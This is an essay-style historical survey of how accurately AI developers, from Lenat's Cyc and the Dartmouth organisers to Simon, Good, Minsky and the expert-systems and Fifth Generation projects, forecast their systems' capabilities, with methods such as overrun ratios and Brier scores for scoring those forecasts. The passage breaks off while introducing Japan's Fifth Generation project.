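# How well AI developers have forecast their own systems' capabilities and timelines

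## What counts as a developer's forecast and how to score one

Since artificial intelligence (AI) became a field of research in the mid-1950s, the people who build AI systems have regularly published predictions about what those systems will do and when, and governments, investors and safety researchers have planned around them. Some of these predictions include a date and a few include a probability, but many include neither, so judging how well developers forecast has to start with identifying the predictions that can be checked.

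Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, made a forecast that comes close to qualifying. He led Cyc, a project to type into a computer by hand the everyday knowledge that newspaper writers assume every reader has. The theory was that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a program needs a great many facts before it can learn new ones quickly. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) expected a "crossover" after which it would be cost-effective to enlarge Cyc by having it learn mostly on its own and from online texts. Work had started in September 1984 and the schedule put the crossover ten years later, so his "tongue-in-cheek" answer to the title's question was "September 1, 1994."

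The choice of day is a joke, but the schedule was serious, and the statement has most of what a checkable forecast needs. Lenat ran the project and knew its staff, tools and pace. The event is loosely defined, but the date is exact. However, the statement gives no probability. We can't tell from the article whether Lenat thought a crossover by 1994 was nearly certain or only somewhat more likely than not, and those two beliefs should be scored differently once the date has passed.

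Lenat's other remarks do not supply the missing probability. The profile *Doug Lenat* opens with Lenat asking how many people ever get "a 2-10% chance of dramatically affecting the way the world works", but that probability is for a much vaguer event with no date. A year after the deadline, Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, recalled starting the project "knowing we had little chance of success", which is hard to reconcile with the "we expect" of 1989. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, advise going only by the words written at the time, because people unconsciously edit their memories of what they predicted. By that rule, later remarks cannot be used to give the 1989 forecast a probability.

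### Forecasts, targets and promises

A developer's forecast is a statement by people building an AI system about what that system, or its direct successors, will do and by when. Several other kinds of statement resemble forecasts, and counting them can make developers look worse, or occasionally better, at forecasting than they were.

A target is a result that a project's members commit to pursuing, whether or not they expect to achieve it. Armstrong and colleagues reprint an example from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the meeting that gave AI its name: "An attempt will be made to find how to make machines use language". Even if the attempt had failed completely, the organisers would not have made a wrong forecast.

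In the next sentence they did make a conditional forecast. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on one or more such problems if its members worked together for a summer. This forecast depends on the people and time that funding buys. If the money never comes, it counts as neither a hit nor a miss. If only half the money comes, the forecast is harder to score, and few forecasters say beforehand what they would conclude in that case.

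A sales promise tells potential funders or customers what a product will do for them. Lenat's 1995 article has a long section on commercial applications, most of which, Lenat acknowledged, were "not yet under way". One was a word processor that would check a document's content and highlight, for instance, a place where the writer promises to address a subject later and never does. Lenat wrote that in a decade Cyc "could help enable" such a program. Lenat had inside knowledge and gave a rough date, but "could help enable" is so weak a claim that hardly any outcome would prove it wrong.

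Finally, some predictions are about the whole field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. Many respondents build AI systems, but none was forecasting a particular system of their own, so the survey measures general opinion about the field and provides little evidence of how well people foresee their own projects.

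Developers' statements often mix targets and forecasts. Lenat wrote that the crossover "was and still is scheduled", which is how people talk about targets, but also that "we expect" it, which is a forecast. It seems fair to score a statement as a forecast when developers say outright that they expect a result. A schedule alone is harder to classify, since a manager may set a tight one just to keep a team moving.

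### Fixing in advance what would count

Resolution criteria are the conditions, fixed in advance, under which a forecast counts as right or wrong. Lenat's forecast of a crossover had none. If Cyc had been reading online texts in 1994 and adding 40% of its new facts that way, supporters and critics could have disagreed about whether the crossover had happened. Lenat could instead have predicted that in September 1994 more than half of the facts added to Cyc would come from texts the program had read without human help, at a lower cost per fact than typing them in. Anyone with the project's logs and accounts could have checked that prediction.

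Most older statements came without criteria for judging them, so a later reader has to extract a checkable claim from the prose. Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version, and they warn against exaggerating claims one dislikes or weakening claims one favours. The extracted claim is often weaker than the original sounded. Its author may also disown it, but Armstrong and colleagues don't consider that a reason to give up the exercise.

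Small changes in a question's wording can affect forecasts more than differences of opinion do. In the survey that gave 2047, researchers who were asked about the "full automation of labor" gave a median of 2116, which is 69 years later. To take predictions on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a human can, forecasting websites must pick a narrower event that a referee can verify. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the websites' dates earlier than the surveys' dates, because a narrower target is easier to achieve.

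### Scoring a date

The simplest score for a statement that gives a date is the overrun ratio, which is the time actually taken divided by the time forecast. A ratio of 1 means on time, 2 means twice as long as forecast, and anything below 1 means early.

*Beware the 'inside view'*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, gives an example from outside AI. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, each member privately wrote down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and centred on two. The team finished eight years later, so the overrun ratio is 8 / 2 = 4.

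That calculation needs an end date, so the ratio for an unresolved forecast, one whose event has not yet happened, has only a lower bound. Lenat's forecast is unresolved. In July 2016, the computer scientist Ernest Davis still described Cyc as hand-crafted in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) and noted that the planned ten-year project was continuing. Almost 32 years had passed since September 1984, so the ratio for the original ten-year schedule was already above 3, and it rises with every further year without a crossover.

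The result also depends on the starting date. Lenat repeated the forecast date in 1989, when about five years remained. About 27 years passed between then and 2016, so the bound measured from 1989 is above 5. Both figures are valid because they score different statements, one made at the outset and the other after five years of experience. The fair practice is to measure both the forecast time and the actual time from the day the forecaster made the statement.

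Averaging only the finished projects makes developers look more punctual than they are, because it leaves out the worst overruns and the outright failures. Unfinished projects don't have exact ratios, but an average over many projects still needs to account for them.

### Scoring a probability

A forecast with a probability calls for a different measure. The usual one comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed. In its common modern form, the Brier score of one forecast is

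(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose Lenat had put 90% on a crossover by 1 September 1994. The crossover did not come, so the score would be (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, close to the worst possible. At 30% it would have been 0.09. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, a useful mark to compare against.

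The square is what keeps forecasters honest. If a forecaster privately believes the chance is q but announces p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse, but this discourages only people who care about the score. The head of a company that is raising money may gain more from sounding certain than from being accurate.

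Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure. Ten actual forecasts scored 0.19 on this scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so an unskilled forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Comparing the two scores shows the forecaster's skill. This comparison is harder to make for AI forecasts because nobody has a long run of similar occasions from which to work out the unskilled forecast.

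Brier also checked the forecasts' calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities matched how often it rained. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained only about half the time when the forecast chance was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but their probabilities were too high. This check needs dozens of forecasts, so it can't be used to judge a developer's single prediction.

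An AGI forecast can be scored before AGI arrives if it gave a probability for a date that has since passed. A forecast that gave 90% to human-level AI by 2000 resolved when 2000 ended, and it scored 0.81. If the same forecast is treated as a predicted arrival date, it is still open and has only a minimum overrun ratio. Most older forecasts gave no such probability. Sarma and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that calibration on AGI is impossible to assess because AGI has not arrived and so no forecast of it has resolved. They also say that people made most historical predictions informally, about fuzzy targets, and that nobody tracked them.

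### Three ways to be wrong

When people say that a forecast about AI failed, they may mean any of three things. The simplest is that the date was wrong, because the event came earlier or later than forecast, or is overdue but may still come. The overrun ratio measures how far off the date was.

A score should separate forecasts of a capability from forecasts of its consequences, because an engineer who correctly forecasts a capability can still be badly wrong about its effects. Kahneman's team took four times as long as it had forecast to finish its textbook, and by then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm and no school ever used the book. For AI, Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, usually inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. With electricity, productivity gains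 across American manufacturing lagged first adoption by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must be as slow, since software can spread almost at once.

A forecast can also be too vague to judge. The original plan for Cyc was to encode the knowledge in 400 sample encyclopedia articles, along with everything a reader would need to know to understand them. Thirty years later, Davis could not establish whether this was still the goal, how close the team had come, or whether the goal was "too hopelessly ill-defined" for an answer. Davis also found no specific task that Cyc was supposed to perform for users, and so no natural way to test it. A forecast like this should get no score, but it should still be counted, because a record of only the checkable forecasts would hide how many could not be checked.

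### Inside view and outside view

An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the project, such as the plan, the people and the progress so far. Kahneman's textbook team took this view when it made its two-year estimate by extrapolating from the two chapters it had already written, which were the easier ones.

An outside view is a forecast based on how similar projects, called the reference class, turned out. When Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on his team, about comparable teams, Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

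Fox had this knowledge all along, yet his own estimate was close to everyone else's. This part of the story is most relevant to AI developers, whose inside knowledge is real but may crowd out what they know about other projects. Psychologists call the resulting underestimates the planning fallacy. The story does not prove that the outside view is more accurate. Kahneman calls the close match between the outside-view estimate and the actual eight years a fluke, and bases his argument on the general case, in which a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

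### Too early and too late

Builders who missed their dates, like Lenat, made the familiar error of forecasting too early, and the event came later or not at all. Forecasts can also be too late. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasts for MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. Forecasters expected the best model to answer 12.7% of the problems correctly by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50.3%. These forecasters were not the models' developers, so the case isn't evidence of builders' own accuracy, but it shows that a correction that pushes every AI date back would sometimes make forecasts worse.

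For anyone preparing safeguards, the harm from a missed forecast depends on the direction of the miss. If a dangerous ability arrives later than forecast, the people who prepared for it have used money and attention early, perhaps on rules that hampered useful work in the meantime. If it arrives sooner, the safeguards may not exist yet. Sarma and colleagues describe both dangers and warn that the second, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution. The Brier score doesn't capture the difference, since 90% on an event that fails to happen and 10% on an event that does happen both score 0.81. The overrun ratio shows the direction of a miss but not how much harm it does. A safety team using a developer's forecast therefore has to estimate how far off the date is likely to be and in which direction, then decide how much earlier than that date to start, given the harm each kind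 of miss would do.

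## What the first AI researchers predicted, 1955 to 1973

The predictions that AI's founders made between 1955 and the early 1970s are the best-known evidence that developers expect advances sooner than they arrive. People usually quote these predictions as single sentences, without their original conditions and definitions, and several look different in the original texts.

### What the Dartmouth organisers expected of one summer

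In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten men spend two months of a summer at Dartmouth studying artificial intelligence. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but they didn't predict when this would happen. For the summer, they predicted only a significant advance on one or more of four problems: making machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

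Armstrong and colleagues judge the proposal's predictions "very wrong", because all of these tasks turned out to be far harder than the organisers thought. That seems too harsh given what the organisers wrote. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, described one result of the meeting in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), his reply to the philosopher, who was an early critic of the field. According to Papert, Minsky proposed some rules of thumb at Dartmouth for proving theorems in Euclid's geometry. Before any program existed, people followed the rules by hand and got an elegant proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image and needs no extra lines. By 1958 a program by H. Gelernter was using Minsky's rules to prove harder theorems, with a facility that Papert thought some high school students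 might envy. On a generous reading, that was a significant advance on one of the listed problems, which would make the forecast correct.

At a conference in 2006, McCarthy said the workshop had not lived up to his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought". He was recalling events from fifty years earlier, but his account doesn't flatter him, which makes it easier to believe.

Armstrong and colleagues explain more persuasively why the organisers' confidence looked reasonable in 1955. The organisers had repeatedly turned complicated problems into simple models and then into working machines, and they assumed that the new problems were of the same kind. Computers already did mathematical work that had once required very skilled people, so nobody had a strong reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. Even then, there were grounds for doubt, because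 the early successes might have been the easy ones. The IBM 701 also had only 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions for 1967

In a joint talk in 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four forecasts about AI, each with a ten-year deadline. They were AI developers themselves. With J. C. Shaw, they had built the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs of theorems in logic. Simon gave the talk on 14 November at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and the text appeared as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The talk was about heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to search selectively when no exact procedure is available.

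The long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that Simon and Newell meant to forecast. They were "willing to make the following predictions", and they based them on recent results and on how fast research was moving. They also warned that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". Within ten years, they said,

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
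2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about the characteristics of such programs.

Simon and Newell gave no probabilities for their predictions. The mathematician Richard Bellman responded to the predictions with a sarcastic *Letter to the Editor* (1958) that offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell took him to be calling their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each charge in turn in their own *Letter to the Editor*.

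In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, according to a twentieth-anniversary article in Scientific American. The match came about 39.5 years after the 1957 talk, against a forecast of 10, so the overrun ratio is just under 4. Under a strict reading, the match might not fulfil the prediction. Crocker (1997), in *Re*, a message to an online mailing list, objected that IBM had tuned Deep Blue to play Kasparov and that it would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a real championship. The 1957 wording says "champion", but since nobody ran a championship that a computer could enter, the match seems a fair substitute.

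Simon did well on his second chess forecast. In Stewart's *Herbert A. Simon* (1994), an interview for the magazine *Omni*, he said he had been off "by a factor of four" and that it would take 40 years instead of 10, which pointed to 1997, three years after the interview. He explained that he had expected a huge increase in work on computer chess, which never came. That may well be why he was wrong, but the only condition he stated in 1957 was about the rules of competition, so the original forecast still counts as a miss.

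There is also a dispute about whether Deep Blue won by the selective search the talk implied. The machine examined 200 million positions a second, which seems far from selective. In Seirawan, Simon and Munakata's *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata argued that knowledge of chess mattered more than speed. IBM had doubled the machine's speed since its 1996 match with Kasparov, but Simon and Munakata calculated that this let it look ahead only a fraction of a move further, while grandmasters saw a change in the quality of its play. The 1957 prediction named no method, so a win by any method would have satisfied it.

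**The theorem.** In 1994 Simon counted this prediction as met by 1967, but he restated it as a computer proving "a significant mathematical theorem", leaving out the requirements that the theorem be new and that the computer discover it. The Logic Theorist had worked on theorems that were already in print. The isosceles triangle proof doesn't qualify either, since the theorem is ancient and Pappus knew the proof around AD 300. Papert was defending Simon in January 1968, two months after the deadline, and had good reason to name an important new theorem if he knew of one. He named none, and he said that a claim about the triangle proof did not imply that computers were anywhere near such a discovery. The prediction therefore missed its date, though how late it was depends on how much human help "discover and prove" allows.

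Simon's evidence for his music prediction was a test he had run himself. He played recordings of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, which Hiller and Isaacson had composed by computer at the University of Illinois, to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing. They found the music "aesthetically interesting". Hiding the composer was good practice, but Simon chose the judges and reported the result from memory, and "interesting" is weaker than the "considerable aesthetic value" he had predicted. A more serious problem is that he had already told his audience in the 1957 talk that a computer at Illinois was composing music and that a competent judge had found the product "aesthetically interesting". If that were enough, the prediction had come true before he made it. He must have meant something more, but he never said how much more.

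**The psychology.** Scoring this prediction fairly would require sampling the theories in psychology journals in 1967 and counting how many were programs or statements about programs. In the 1994 interview Simon conceded that "we could quibble about the word most", but pointed out that psychologists widely accepted the General Problem Solver, a later program of his and Newell's, and a number of others. Even so, a few accepted programs do not amount to most theories. The second half of the prediction is also very loose, because almost any theory that treats the mind as processing information could pass as a qualitative statement about a program. Simon's own standard was stricter. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as saying that programs that simulate human thought have the same claim to be theories as the differential equations of physics.

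Simon counted three of his four predictions as fulfilled within the ten years. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), a blog post about AI and military management, counts only one, fulfilled thirty years late. Going by the original wording, I would count two misses by November 1967 and two predictions too vague to score. In Rapaport and Simon's email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon still called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

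Simon made a fifth prediction in the same talk, and people quote it even more often. He said machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". The prediction is not scored here because he gave no date.

### Good's moving dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave dates for human-level machines four times in eleven years. He was not building such a machine, so these are predictions about the field. They are useful because he gave numbers and published his revisions. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

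| Year | What Good expected | When | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (about 1972 to 1989) | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines able to tackle the hardest problems of science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", "more probable than not" | By the end of the twentieth century | up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take 10 years | 24 |

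The first guess comes from Good's IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). The guess assumed that the brain would be built within the next hundred years, which Good thought "odds on". He expected a good enough machine to design a better one and so set off an "explosion", and he added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. The 1962 guess included a price of $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or roughly $50 million to $5 billion.

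Between 1962 and 1970, Good's predicted date moved back by sixteen years. The events in the table are not identical, so the comparison is rough, but he evidently expected a longer wait in 1970 than he had in 1962. The third date is harder to place. It appeared in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces a note in which Good says he finished the first draft in April 1963 and the amended version in May 1964. He may therefore have written it only months after guessing 1978. Someone whose best guess is 1978 should be much more than just over 50% confident that the machine will arrive by 2000, so either Good had already become less sure or he was predicting a more capable machine.

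Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century can be given a Brier score, because the century has ended. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, and none existed in 2000. Any probability above 50% therefore scores worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. The 1962 forecast, treated as a forecast of 16 years, had an overrun ratio above 2 by 2000, when 38 years had passed.

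Good's optimism rested partly on a story that was not quite true. Good (1962) conceded that programs had not yet produced much really original thought, but wrote that some of their proofs were better than their programmers would have found, citing the isosceles triangle proof. As Papert tells it, people had produced that proof by hand from Minsky's rules. As the story spread, people first said that a program had generated a new proof, and later that a computer had invented it.

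### What Minsky and McCarthy put their names to

Minsky said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 and lived until 2016, but because he said "may", the statement could not turn out to be wrong. By 1967, he was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and that people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and the forecast was wrong.

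McCarthy's early date is less certain. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963, his goal was to have a fully intelligent machine within ten years, which Moravec called "then-plausible". This secondhand account, written 25 years later, describes a goal, which may not have been a forecast. If McCarthy expected to reach it by 1973, he was badly wrong. By 1977 he was telling a reporter that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take "five to 500 years". That range reflected how little anyone knew, but it was so wide that almost nothing that happened in McCarthy's lifetime could have contradicted it.

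### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This is probably the most quoted early forecast. Moshe Vardi, then editor of *Communications of the ACM*, quoted it in an editorial on whether the future needs people, but he omitted the words "within twenty years" and remarked only that Simon's timing was off.

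Simon was writing about which jobs people would hold in 1980. He argued that people and machines would divide the work by comparative advantage, with people keeping the tasks in which machines' productivity lead was smallest. He expected these to include handling rough physical environments, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of open-ended problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser concludes that it "isn't so clear" that Simon was talking about human-level machine intelligence.

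I think the context helps Simon less than Muehlhauser suggests. Because of comparative advantage, people could keep jobs even if machines were better at everything, just as a surgeon who is the fastest typist in the hospital still does well to hire a typist. Simon himself wrote that machines would "technologically" be able to do any work, but that "economically" people would still have plenty to do. His forecast of what machines could do was false in 1980. His forecast of the consequences was much more sensible, since people in 1980 still drove the earth-movers and dealt with customers in person. The usual quotation leaves out this second forecast, which makes it look as if Simon expected human work to end.

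### The "three to eight years" in Life magazine

On 20 November 1970 *Life* published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be at genius level. If Minsky said this, his forecast was badly wrong, since no such machine existed by 1978.

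Darrach printed the quotation as Minsky's exact words from a conversation they had, which supports its accuracy. He also wrote that he had checked the timetable with other researchers, many of whom found it somewhat wishful and commonly said "give us 15 years". Minsky's 1967 statement shows that he was an optimist.

According to two histories of AI that Muehlhauser consulted, by Daniel Crevier and Pamela McCorduck, Minsky protested when the article came out and wrote a rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Others complained too, including Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article. Raphael said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context, and that Darrach described seeing Shakey hurry from office to office when nobody had demonstrated the robot to him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's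 name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey, once programmed with basic instructions, could explore the moon for months with no direction from Earth, although according to Crevier the robot could barely get along a straight corridor.

Minsky's defence also has a weakness. In the 1997 interview he said he had agreed at the time with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no trace of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, and it is hard to reconcile with his being "convinced" in 1967 that a generation would be enough. Muehlhauser had also not yet found a copy of the original rebuttal. Minsky may therefore have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. The quotation is still doubtful, because its only source is unreliable. The 1967 statement, which Minsky published himself, is a better example of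 his overconfidence.

### How common the optimism was

Not all the founders shared these views. Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that the question of what to do if machines became smarter than people was "a long way in the future" and might never arise. He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but little that was spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells. In a widely read 1960 paper, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That would give people perhaps 15 years of working in partnership with computers, though Licklider said the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

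At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could with the right program read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, was not persuaded and replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose between 20 and 50 years, and 42%, the largest group, chose more than 50 (rounding brings the total to 101%). The first group's predictions had failed by 1992, and the second group's had failed by 2022 on most definitions. Darrach had reported two years before the survey that "give us 15 years" was a common remark, but only about a quarter of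 these researchers chose 20 years or less. The survey didn't measure how confident they were, so their calibration is unknown.

Muehlhauser concludes that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real, and the strongest the field had seen, but that people commonly exaggerate it. This fits the original texts. Simon, Minsky and Good did expect far too much too soon, but two of the most famous quotations are weaker evidence than they appear. His conclusion is still one person's impression from what he calls a short study, for which he read or skimmed several histories and looked up many of the original predictions. Only five of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Most early publications in the field don't discuss how fast it would progress, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write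 about it. The 1972 survey partly avoids this problem because it also recorded the views of people who might never have published a date, but he knew of no other survey on the question until 2005.

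## Meeting a technical target without delivering a useful system: expert systems and the Fifth Generation

After the early 1970s, AI researchers rarely published dates for human-level machines. Muehlhauser found only three such forecasts by individuals between 1971 and 1992. Developers turned to programs that would do part of one specialist's job, and to the computers that would run them. They now promised specific numbers, such as how many rules a program would hold or how many steps a machine would take per second. Numerical forecasts are easier to check, but a developer can meet one and still build a system that few people use.

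A specification is a set of measurable properties that a system must have. Its purpose is what people wanted the system for. Suppose a firm orders a translation program that knows 100,000 words and answers within a second, because it wants to spend less on translators. If the program meets both requirements but the translators have to redo all its work, the firm has got what it specified and missed what it wanted. A forecast that a system will be useful therefore combines two estimates:

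P(useful) = P(specification met) × P(useful, if the specification is met)

Someone who gives a system a 90% chance of meeting its specification, and a 30% chance of being useful if it does, should expect a useful system only 27% of the time. This leaves out the small chance that a system misses its specification and proves useful anyway. Developers know a great deal about whether a system will meet its specification, but whether it will then be useful depends on customers, rival products and whether anyone specified the right thing. For the same reason, a high benchmark score today doesn't guarantee a useful model.

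### R1 and the systems that followed it

An expert system imitates a specialist by applying rules that programmers have collected from one. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of an American research programme, describes its two parts: a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules of the form "if this, then that", and an inference engine, which applies them to the case at hand. Edward Feigenbaum's team at Stanford developed DENDRAL, which many people regard as the first expert system, in the 1960s. The team interviewed scientists about how they worked out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements, then turned the answers into rules. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's success depended above all on the amount and quality of its expert knowledge. He called this "the knowledge principle".

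The best-known commercial success was R1, also called XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University delivered the first version in 1980 to Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, which used it to configure the parts for each customer's order. By 1986 the company estimated that R1 was saving it $40 million a year. Although that figure is the company's own, it is believable because by 1988 the company was running 40 expert systems and planning more.

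R1's savings were a poor guide to the value of other expert systems. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and estimated that they saved it a total of $10 million a year. That is an average of $100,000 per system, one four-hundredth of R1's savings. DuPont's systems may still have been good value if they were small and cheap to build, but anyone who multiplied R1's savings by the number of companies buying expert systems would have greatly overestimated the total savings.

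Collecting the rules was slow, and programmers had to start again for each new field. It took twenty person-years to produce 475 rules for MYCIN, an expert system for medical diagnosis that Feigenbaum helped develop. The finished programs were also brittle, meaning they failed abruptly on cases their rules did not cover. MYCIN had only its rules, whereas a doctor facing an unfamiliar illness can also use general knowledge about bodies and people. Lenat's Cyc project was partly an attempt to supply that general knowledge.

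Large expert systems were also hard to maintain. Someone had to rewrite the rules about a product line whenever the manufacturer changed a product, and with thousands of rules that affected one another, it was hard to predict what a change would do. Supporters of the technology had counted easy revision as one of its strengths, which was probably true for systems with a few hundred rules. In 1992 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led research at an expert-systems company, wrote that the field still had no theory for enlarging such systems "without loss of intelligibility of performance".

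### The general-purpose tool

Feigenbaum expected much more than a series of custom-built programs. Compute! (1983) summarised the view he shared with the writer Pamela McCorduck that a coming generation of computers would work at a level far beyond anything then familiar. That forecast is too vague to score, but his commercial plans were more definite. He advised the company IntelliCorp to turn MYCIN's inference engine into a general-purpose "shell", which would become an expert system in any field once a customer loaded the rules. He had also invited 19 colleagues to co-found Teknowledge with him, which set out to build a similar tool.

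Both companies won contracts from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for a programme that it expected to cost about $600 million in its first five years, reported that expert systems then had about 2,000 rules on average and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. At MYCIN's rate, writing 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. The planners knew that writing rules was the bottleneck, so they also called for software that would take in knowledge directly from experts, texts and data. Their forecast for expert systems depended on this software, which did not exist yet.

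The general-purpose tool never arrived. Roland reports that Teknowledge's version came late and fell short, and that the company could not sell it. General Motors, one of its main investors, wanted software in the widely used language C, but Teknowledge had written the tool in Lisp, which AI researchers preferred. At IntelliCorp, individual researchers solved their own parts of the problem, but nobody made the parts work together. Both companies went back to designing custom systems for individual clients, which was the business that the general tool was supposed to replace. The custom work was useful and kept them in business when most of their competitors closed.

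### The researchers who warned of an "AI winter"

Other AI researchers saw the disappointment coming. In 1984, senior scientists held a panel on whether the public expected too much of AI. The moderator, Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote R1), described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that excessive expectations would "eventually result in disaster". He called this disaster an "AI Winter", a term now used for a period when disappointed investors and governments stop funding the field.

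*Fortune* reported similar doubts. According to a 1984 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank argued that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. The article's author expected the systems to beat human experts in only a few very specialised uses. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT had told the magazine that he feared "romantic expectations" would end in great disappointment, "as happened before".

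McDermott's warning is hard to score as a forecast because it had no date or probability, and he gave it hoping to prevent what it described. It was right about the direction. By 1987 the market for computers built to run Lisp was collapsing, and the new companies were delivering products more slowly than their investors had expected. That September Jack Schwartz, a sceptic about expert systems, took over DARPA's computing office, and he soon told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp not to expect more money for their tools.

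Developers in the early 1980s therefore made different forecasts. Those who had lived through the failed predictions of the 1960s seem to have been more cautious, and they had the kind of outside view that Kahneman's textbook team ignored. Money may also have influenced the forecasts, since IntelliCorp had given Feigenbaum a large block of shares and a seat on its board.

### What Japan set out to build

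Japan's Fifth Generation project is the clearest case of developers meeting a specification without achieving its purpose. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry started it in April 1982 and set up a research institute, ICOT, to run it. IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* puts the cost at about 54 billion yen over 11 years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts that to $417 million and counts about 100 young engineers on the project.

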